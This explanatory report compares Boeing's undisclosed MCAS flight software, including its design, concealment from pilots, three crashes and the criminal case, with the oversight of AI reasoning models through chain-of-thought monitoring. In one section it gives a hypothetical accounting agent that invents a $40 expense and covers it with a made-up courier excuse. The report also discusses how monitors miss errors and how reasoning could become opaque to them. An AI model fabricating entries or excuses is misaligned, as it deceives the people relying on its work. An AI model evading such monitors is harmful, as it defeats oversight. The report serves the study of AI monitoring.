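# Readable AI reasoning and the undisclosed 737 MAX flight software as aids to oversight

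## What an overseer can read in a cockpit and in a reasoning model

The Boeing 737 MAX is the latest version of a single-aisle airliner that has flown since the 1960s. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit differently on the wing. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with the older aircraft, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor data triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

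An AI reasoning model writes out intermediate steps for itself before or between its actions and answers. This text is called its chain of thought (CoT). Most of it is in ordinary language, and an overseer can read it while the model is still working.

The Lion Air crew was supervising a system it had never heard of, whereas people who oversee an AI model know that it is there and can also read its reasoning. This difference suggests that the 737 MAX, where automation overpowered the people who were supposed to supervise it, overstates how hard AI oversight has to be. The point about readable reasoning has support in the industry. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presents chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box", but warns in the same passage that the opportunity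 could be lost.

### How a crew supervises automation

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automatic systems. They first learn about these systems from the manufacturer's flight crew operations manual, which explains what systems an aircraft has and how to use them. Training, partly in simulators, turns that knowledge into habit. In the air, lights, messages and sounds show the state of the systems, and checklists give the steps for a named failure, so a crew under pressure does not have to work the problem out from scratch.

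How useful a warning is depends on what its readers have been told about the system. The 737 MAX has sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS acted on their readings. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) points out that knowing the sensors disagree doesn't help pilots who don't know that the disagreement can affect MCAS.

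Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the manual did not describe MCAS and that pilots had no training in how to override it. Michael Desmond, the editor of MSDN Magazine, pointed out that no light or sound showed that MCAS had activated or failed, and that it had no checklist of its own. Pilots were expected to take an unwanted activation for a runaway trim motor, one that moves the stabilizer without a command, and to use the existing checklist to shut the motor off.

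The design therefore relied on crews to recognize a fault from its effects, whether or not they knew about MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the accident crews did not respond as the safety assessments had assumed. Aerospace America quotes the board as explaining that several simultaneous alerts can increase a crew's workload, and that the combination in these accidents did not prompt the pilots to carry out the right procedure immediately. In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent to the crews' position is an action-only monitor, which has access to a system's actions and outputs but not its reasoning. Any advantage an overseer gains from reading the reasoning is an advantage over this kind of monitor.

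### Why a reasoning model writes its steps down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs a calculation through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so every token gets the same depth of calculation, however hard the question is.

A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a result from a high layer can reach a lower one only by way of a token the model writes, which then enters at the lowest layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading the reasoning on this fact.

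If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a model with *L* layers can run the calculation through at most *L* layers without writing anything down. If the model writes *T* tokens along the way, the limit rises to roughly *L* × *T*. For example, a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run the calculation through about 100,000 layers in sequence instead of 100. Working on paper helps a person do long multiplication in much the same way, and Korbak and colleagues describe the CoT as working memory.

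This explains why long step-by-step work tends to pass through text. Some of the information the model uses must be in that text, but a person may not be able to understand it. Models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and further training could erode that habit. A model also doesn't have to write out its reasoning for problems short enough to finish inside its layers. Its no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that this capability improves as the underlying models get better at predicting text. The design of the models could change too. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organization, warns about "opaque recurrence", in which internal results feed back into the calculation without ever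 becoming text.

Training gives a separate reason to expect some candor in a CoT. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning can then contain things that training penalizes in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues note that step-by-step explanations from an ordinary chatbot lack this advantage, because training has already pushed everything the chatbot writes towards looking helpful and harmless.

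### Who does the reading

A monitor is a person or, usually, another AI model that reads a system's reasoning, its actions or both and flags what looks wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a common choice now for monitoring agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as browsers and code. The obvious reason is that agents produce far more text than any staff could read as it appears. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally, and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models.

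In practice, an overseer usually reads a model's reasoning by having a second model read it and a person look at whatever the second model flags. This has an advantage over a cockpit because the reasoning comes before the action, and software can hold the action back while the second model reads. The operators can then have the action blocked, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. A crew can't stop the aircraft in mid-air to look something up. But pilots read their own instruments, while the person overseeing the AI depends on the second model's judgment.

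The developer has the raw CoT, the full text as generated, but users often get only a CoT summary, a shortened or rewritten version. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, observe that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This complicates the comparison with the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS, but the pilots using Boeing's product did not. The pilots' closest counterpart may be the customer who runs an AI agent and sees only summaries, rather than the developer.

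### Before, during and after

An overseer can get information from a description of the system before it operates, a live signal while it operates, and a record afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes a similar division between auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents after they occur. The table sorts the cockpit's sources of information and the reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT) into these three stages.

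| Source of information | When it helps | What it supplies | For MCAS, at the first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before | A description of the system and how to use it | Nothing |
| Warning light | During | A signal whose meaning the crew has already learned | Nothing |
| Flight recorder | Afterwards | A timed record for investigators | Evidence that MCAS had triggered |
| Chain of thought | During, if a monitor reads it in time; afterwards, if someone keeps it | Written steps towards an answer or action | No equivalent |

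Fortune (2018) reported within weeks of the crash that flight recorder data showed MCAS repeatedly sending the Lion Air jet into a dive after a sensor had wrongly signaled a stall. A stored CoT can play a similar role, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists it among the things that can help investigators identify causes.

A chain of thought can't replace a manual, because it doesn't exist until the model starts on a task. Developers read reasoning from tests before they release a model, but this is only a sample of past behavior, and someone still has to guess from it what the model will do in situations the tests left out. MCAS was much simpler, and Boeing could have described it to pilots in about a page.

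This weakens the argument as stated. The Lion Air crew most obviously lacked an advance description of the flight software, and a CoT does not describe a model's behavior in advance. It does provide a live signal, which the crew also lacked, and that signal takes less preparation to read than a warning light. A pilot has to learn what an amber light means, whereas an overseer who knows English can understand most of what a sentence means without special training, at least while the model uses words in their usual senses.

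### Readable, faithful and monitorable

Suppose an agent balancing a small firm's accounts comes out $40 short and enters an invented $40 expense. Its reasoning might read, "I can't find the missing 40, so I'll add an expense to close the gap." Anyone can read this reasoning, and it is faithful because it reflects what produced the action. It also makes the agent's behavior monitorable, meaning that a monitor can tell from the evidence that the agent is misbehaving.

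Now suppose the text reads "The missing 40 is probably a courier fee," although nothing in the files mentions a courier. The text is as readable as before but no longer faithful, because the agent made the entry to balance the books and the courier is an excuse. A monitor with access to the files could still catch the agent by looking for a receipt. Conversely, an agent might state its true reasons in technical terms that the monitor doesn't understand well enough to fault.

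Monitorability therefore depends on the text, the monitor and what else the monitor can see. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence.

Li and colleagues report a case in which graders missed an error in reasoning they could read. An open model, DeepSeek-14B, had analyzed pieces of computer code for security flaws. Three OpenAI models were given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and graded 59 of the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time. The graders unanimously accepted one analysis's claim that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its memory. An independent human expert with the same material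 rejected the claim because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way.

The two human graders agreed with each other moderately well, while the AI graders barely agreed with either of them, which suggests that the material contained information the AI graders missed. However, the sample is small, and finding a technical mistake is a different task from noticing a stated plan to cheat.

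Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Other researchers have shown that models can leave out factors that drove their answers. Emmons and colleagues, as summarized by Li and colleagues, argue that monitorability is the property that matters for monitoring at run time. The courier example partly supports their view, since a flimsy excuse is enough reason to stop a payment. The excuse would be less useful to an investigator trying to establish why the agent invented the expense.

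A monitor's success can also make the CoT look more useful than it is. In a second test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no sign that the reasoning had helped. The fair comparison is with a monitor that sees only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is encouraging on this point, as it describes reading the CoT as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

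### Earlier comparisons of the 737 MAX with AI

Several authors have compared the 737 MAX to AI, mostly to draw other lessons. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) uses MCAS to argue for redundant sensors and for automation that people can override. Two posts on the forum LessWrong treat the case as a problem of goals. *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure* describes a system that kept reactivating despite its operators' corrections, and *A real life example of an aligned system* describes one that did what its designers intended but acted on false data and killed people. Shneiderman comes closest to the question of disclosure. He discusses the missing manual entry and argues for audit trails modeled on flight recorders, but he was writing in 2020, before reasoning models existed. None of these works compares the pilots' ignorance of MCAS with an overseer's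 ability to read a model's reasoning, so that comparison is this report's own.

The most recent comparison, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It is mainly about how organizations drift towards accidents, and it draws on the 737 MAX, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Three Mile Island reactor. Barkett and colleagues consider AI failures harder to read than engineering failures, because an investigator can inspect a physical part and reconstruct a chain of causes, whereas the faults of AI systems are diffuse and hard to measure. If they are right, AI is harder to oversee. But they are describing what investigators can read after an accident, whereas the Lion Air crew needed to understand MCAS within minutes, in the air.

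## How MCAS worked and why it was left out of the pilots' manuals

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because its designers in the 1960s expected passengers to board by stairs and ground crews to lift luggage by hand. The previous version's engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones farther forward and higher up. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack. When the nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

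The problem appeared in a test maneuver called a wind-up turn, a sharp, fast, corkscrew-like turn that airline passengers should never experience. US rules require the control column to resist smoothly as the pilot pulls it back, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. MCAS restored the resistance by tilting the stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep it up. The Justice Department's January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing notes that without a fix, the FAA could have found the aircraft unfit for certification.

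### The logic, step by step

Pilots raise and lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. Thumb switches on the control wheel tilt the whole stabilizer, which pilots call trimming. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough, pulling on the column can no longer hold the nose up. MCAS worked on the stabilizer, in this order:

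1. The flight computer read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight and alternated between them.
2. The computer checked that the autopilot was off and that the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were up.
3. If the angle of attack was above a set threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took a little over nine seconds. At higher speeds the limit was smaller.
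4. If the angle of attack then fell below the threshold, MCAS reset.
5. If the pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS stopped and also reset. Five seconds after the pilot let go, it could start again with a fresh allowance of up to 2.5 degrees, provided the sensor still read high.

The speed and the five-second interval come from Boeing's notices to airlines in November 2018, after the first crash. A bulletin on November 6 gave the interval without mentioning MCAS, and a message on November 10 named the system and gave the speed.

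Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner. According to the House committee, the tanker's version takes readings from at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has less power to push the nose down. A tanker pilot can also switch it off by pulling back on the stick, while a MAX pilot had to go through the checklist for a runaway trim motor.

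### What happened when the sensor was wrong

With a working sensor, this logic corrects itself. MCAS lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, and the system resets. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, this correction fails because the reading stays high however far the nose drops.

Suppose the sensor reads 20 degrees too high and the aircraft is slow enough for MCAS to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. Each time the nose drops, the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees and releases the switches. The table shows the stabilizer's position in degrees nose-down from where it started.

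| Activation | When MCAS starts | When MCAS stops | After the pilot trims back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Each round leaves the stabilizer one degree further nose-down, and three rounds take about a minute. More generally, if the pilot trims back *p* degrees between activations, the stabilizer reaches 2.5*n* − *p*(*n* − 1) degrees nose-down at the end of the *n*th activation. It stays within 2.5 degrees only if the pilot trims back the full 2.5 degrees every time.

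The pilot's correction also restarted the cycle, even if it was only a brief touch of the trim switches. A pilot who trimmed a little and waited to see what happened therefore let MCAS move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees. To end the cycle, the crew had to cut power to the trim motor.

A few degrees can make the plane hard to control. When Indonesian investigators tried MCAS in a simulator, two activations that the pilot did not counter made the control column "too heavy" to move.

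### The 2016 redesign

The first version of MCAS was much weaker. It could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, which the pilot in the example would have easily undone. It also activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, which is the extra load that a tight turn puts on an aircraft.

Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, the two senior managers of the MAX program approved a version of MCAS that worked there too. A slow approach to a stall does not produce a high g-force, so at low speed MCAS had to work without that trigger. Its maximum movement rose to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old limit. The House committee took both limits from Boeing's internal engineering documents, one from July 2015 and the other dated March 30, 2016. According to the Justice Department,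 MCAS had worked between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound) and now worked from about Mach 0.2. That covered nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft, including the minutes around takeoff and landing.

Some Boeing engineers saw the danger. In December 2015, one asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting a week later concluded that a false reading would also set off other systems, that MCAS was small by comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

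Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. By the arithmetic above, this holds only if the pilot fully reverses every activation or cuts the power early.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with little extra training. The FAA grades such training from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. A pilot could finish Level B in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally required a full-flight simulator, and airlines had to pay for the simulator time and lose the revenue the pilot would have earned by flying. Boeing made Level B a design objective. In May 2013 the program's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed the training level among the open risks and mentioned MCAS in connection with it.

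Later that month a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the system. An entry in the company's tracking database included a complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changes to manuals and training. The entry also included a proposal to drop the name MCAS and describe the function as a revision of speed trim, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. According to the group's minutes from June 7, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact." The group decided to use the name inside Boeing and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

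At this stage, Boeing told both an airline and the FAA about MCAS. In July 2014 its technical pilots gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation, in which two slides described MCAS as working outside normal flight. The information did not reach Southwest's pilots. In June 2015 Boeing briefed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need. Boeing said MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was accurate at the time.

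The redesign of MCAS was approved on the morning of March 30, 2016. A few hours later, at 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew," meaning that pilots wouldn't notice it, and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The redesign had made this last claim inaccurate, but the FAA official didn't know about the redesign and agreed to the request.

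The House committee could not establish that Forkner knew of the redesign either, though the timing looks damning. The Justice Department's account suggests that he did not. According to that account, Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator session on November 15, 2016, and told a colleague about it in a chat that began "shocker alert." He wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.

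The Aircraft Evaluation Group had provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, partly because it believed that MCAS was confined to wind-up turns. Boeing later admitted that its two technical pilots did not correct this belief. In comments that the group received a week after the chat, Boeing asked it to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying the system was "outside normal operating envelope." The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017.

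The group published its report on July 5, 2017, requiring no more than Level B training and not mentioning MCAS. Boeing had to incorporate the report into the manuals and training material for US airlines, so these also left out MCAS. Boeing put the cost of simulator training for the MAX at $243.6 million, and the Justice Department treated that sum as the company's gain from the deception.

Other Boeing employees had told the FAA about the wider speed range, but they told the staff who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which was responsible for pilot training, worked in a separate part of the agency and so did not have the correct information.

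### Boeing's reasons

Boeing has defended the omission on several grounds. Its chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in October 2019 that training material should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft and should not "educate them on the system details." Extra information makes it harder for a crew under pressure to find the important parts of a manual. The runaway-trim checklist that Boeing relied on also did not require a crew to know the cause, and MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system.

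Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the regulator. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, it pointed out that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing provided such information but objects to how Boeing presented it. It cites the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification. The panel found that disconnected groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so FAA staff had trouble seeing what the system could do.

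Boeing's case for leaving out the first version of MCAS is reasonable, because that version was weak and worked only in a maneuver no airline pilot should fly. The case is much weaker for the version Boeing sold, which could act shortly after takeoff and move the stabilizer four times as far. The colleague in the November 2016 chat, a Boeing technical pilot, thought the change belonged in the pilots' documents. The colleague's first reaction to the news was that they would have to update the description of speed trim in "vol 2," apparently the volume of the manual that describes the aircraft's systems.

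Another problem with the argument that crews needed only the symptoms is that crews could misread them. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash points out that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. Because speed trim is normal, that crew would have no reason to reach for a checklist. The minutes from 2013 also show that employees were thinking about cost and training early on, though clarity may have played a part later. The committee considers it difficult to know whether removing MCAS from the manuals was deliberate deception or poor judgment.

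### The missing cockpit signals

Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS, which might have told pilots something about the system even without a manual entry. A design memo from November 8, 2012 includes a mock-up of the light. In May 2014 the sender of an internal email rated an MCAS failure as minor if the cockpit alerted the crew to it and major if it did not, and asked what the crew would do with the information. Boeing dropped the light. John Hamilton, then the chief engineer of its airliner division, later said that the existing light for a speed trim failure covered the same function.

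The light might well have stayed dark in both crashes, because it was meant to come on when MCAS failed to activate, and in both cases MCAS activated when it should not have. Its main benefit would probably have come earlier. Every pilot would have known from the light's label that MCAS existed, and the manual would have had to explain it.

A second signal, the "AOA disagree" alert, was more directly related to the actual fault. It was supposed to appear on the flight display when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment on every MAX, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of them.

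The problem began as a software mistake. In November 2014 Boeing told its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should not depend on the angle-of-attack indicator, a dial that airlines could buy as an extra. The following year Collins fixed an unrelated display fault in a way that made the alert depend on the dial. Boeing tested the fix and accepted it without noticing the error. It found out in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, and decided to put off the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines about the problem but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that did not work.

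The manual that Boeing produced for Lion Air in August 2018 described and pictured the alert as working, but it could not work on the airline's aircraft because Lion Air had not bought the dial. The manual also left out MCAS, the software that could push the nose down.

Boeing maintains that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classed the alert as critical to safety. The House committee considers the missing alert a lost opportunity, mainly because a working one could have prompted mechanics to check the faulty sensor before the final flight. That seems a better argument for the alert than any help it could have given pilots who had never heard of MCAS.

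### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. In return, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions." It also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

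The agreement dates the conspiracy from November 2016, and the Justice Department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee traces the effort to play down MCAS back to 2013 and assigns responsibility much more widely. Both accounts can be right, because many decisions that were not crimes helped keep MCAS out of the manuals.

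Prosecutors also charged Forkner personally, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. His trial was about whether he had defrauded Boeing's airline customers, whereas Boeing's admission concerned the government, so the verdict doesn't invalidate the admission. But it does mean no court has convicted anyone of a crime over the concealment of MCAS.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that December. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again accepted the facts as true and also accepted that they amounted to a violation of law, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the new deal would cost Boeing a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation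 and spending on safety and quality. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He held that he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the victims' families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but the Fifth Circuit (2026) refused on March 31, 2026, and declined in May to rehear the case. Its decision took formal effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can reopen the matter if Boeing breaks the new agreement during its two-year term.

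### A description that already existed

MCAS always issued the same command for the same sensor reading, speed, flap position and pilot inputs, so an engineer with the specification could work out in advance what it would do, as in the example above. Boeing described much of this in an internal document on the requirements for MCAS, which it issued in six versions between July 2015 and June 2018. All six also recorded that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot reacted slowly to an unwanted activation. Boeing could find no record of having shared any of them with the FAA.

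Knowledge of the system was patchy even inside the company. Teal approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The technical pilots, whose job was to inform the FAA's training office, learned of the wider speed range from a simulator. But each of them could have learned these details by asking the right colleague. When the chief technical pilot asked a senior engineer about the speed range in November 2016, the engineer confirmed it.

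Twelve days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a message that explained what MCAS did, when it activated and how it reset. It could have put the same explanation in the manual before the MAX entered service. The developer of a reasoning model has no comparable description to share, even if it wants to disclose everything, because the model's behavior came from training and nobody wrote it down as a set of rules beforehand.

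## Three 737 MAX flights and what the crews knew

A false sensor reading set off MCAS on three flights, and one of the three crews landed safely. The crews had different amounts of information about the system, so comparing the flights helps in judging how much harm Boeing's silence did. The two Lion Air crews, who flew the same aircraft on October 28 and 29, 2018, had not been told about MCAS. By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019, Boeing had named the system to airlines, and pilots had instructions for dealing with it. The comparison is only rough because the crews also differed in experience, and the sensor error was about three times as large on the Ethiopian flight.

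### The crew that landed

On October 28 the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the whole flight. The false reading also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side, which set off the IAS DISAGREE (airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (altitude) alerts. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds once the flaps were up. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and this happened several times before they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself.

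The captain disconnected the electric trim motor with the two cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots did not need to know the cause. The captain tested the motor by switching it off, on and off again, and learned what to do regardless of what was driving it. But it took several activations before he worked this out.

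The captain also passed on only part of what he had learned. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the pressure in the control-feel system. The aircraft's log had no entry about the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist. Indonesian investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, concluded that the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew therefore lacked information that would have helped them. If the captain had heard of MCAS, he might have named the fault and given a more useful report.

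### Lion Air 610

The next morning the aircraft took off with the same sensor error, and the captain's stick shaker started again. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. MCAS activated when the pilots retracted the flaps, and again about five seconds after they had trimmed the nose back up. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not activate with the flaps extended, but the pilots had no way of knowing that. They retracted the flaps again, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

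Knowing that MCAS activated only with the flaps up would probably have helped the Lion Air 610 crew more than anything else in Boeing's description of the system. A pilot who knew this could have left the flaps out and returned to Jakarta.

For most of those six minutes the crew countered each activation, but they never used the cutout switches or turned to the runaway stabilizer checklist. The captain had evidently found a way to keep the aircraft flying, though he didn't know why it worked. *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance* (2019) points out that when he handed control to the first officer, he did not mention the difficulty or the repeated nose-up trimming the aircraft needed. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff. The Indonesian investigators also criticized the crew's manual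 flying, use of checklists and communication.

### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots afterwards

Boeing issued a bulletin for the flight crew operations manual on November 6, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive a day later, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) gave operators three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimated that this would take one hour's work per aircraft and cost $3,825 for all 45 aircraft on the US register. Boeing sent its message to airlines on November 10.

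| Information | Boeing bulletin, November 6 | FAA directive, November 7 | Boeing message, November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the system | Missing | Missing | Included |
| Size of each movement | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second |
| Restart after the pilot trims | After 5 seconds | Repetition mentioned, no interval | Repetition mentioned, no interval |
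| Works only with flaps up | Missing | Missing | Included |
| Works only with autopilot off | Included, but ambiguous | Missing | Included |
| Cutout switches stop it | Included | Included | Included |

The FAA's directive listed nine possible signs of a false reading, including a stick shaker active on only one side, airspeed readings that disagreed and an autopilot that would not engage. If the stabilizer moved without a command and any of these signs appeared, pilots were to follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The FAA referred to MCAS only as a "command of pitch trim to improve longitudinal handling characteristics."

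The FAA also told pilots that electric trim "can be used" to relieve the force on the column before they cut off the motor. It did not say they might have to do this, or that the hand-operated trim wheel could be too stiff to turn afterwards. Boeing's bulletin was somewhat stronger. It warned that the stabilizer could run to its nose-down limit unless pilots fully countered each movement and used the cutoff switches.

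Many pilots were angry to learn about MCAS this way. The union for American Airlines pilots told its members that Boeing's message was the first description of the system they had seen. One MAX captain wrote in a report to NASA's confidential safety database that it was unconscionable to have pilots fly the aircraft without adequate training or documentation, and asked what else they did not know. At a meeting in late November, union pilots told Boeing executives that they deserved to know what was on their aircraft. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, replied that he wasn't sure understanding the system would have changed the outcome of the Lion Air flight, according to a recording that became public the following year.

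### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines had sent its crews the new information through a document system called Logipad. France's accident investigator, the BEA, notes that the airline could not tell from Logipad whether the pilots had read or understood it. Regulators had required airlines to give pilots instructions but not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. It is therefore unclear how much this crew knew.

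The times below come from EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:38:43 | The captain's stick shaker starts. The left sensor soon reads 74.5 degrees, the right about 15. |
| 5:38:55 | The captain makes the first of three attempts to engage the autopilot. |
| 5:39:23 | The autopilot engages. |
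| 5:39:45 | The captain calls for the flaps to come up. |
| 5:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects. |
| 5:40:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds. |
| 5:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds. |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS activates again. |
| 5:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds. |
| 5:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the captain agrees. |
| 5:41:20 | The overspeed warning starts and continues until the end. |
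| 5:41:47 | The first officer tries the trim wheel and soon reports that it isn't working. |
| 5:43:12 | The crew tries the autopilot again. At about this time, short electric trim inputs show that the trim motor is back on. |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS activates for the last time. |
| 5:43:44 | The recording ends. |

The crew cut off the motor about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, whereas the Lion Air 610 crew never cut it off. The notices may well have helped, but the first officer could also have remembered the general runaway stabilizer procedure.

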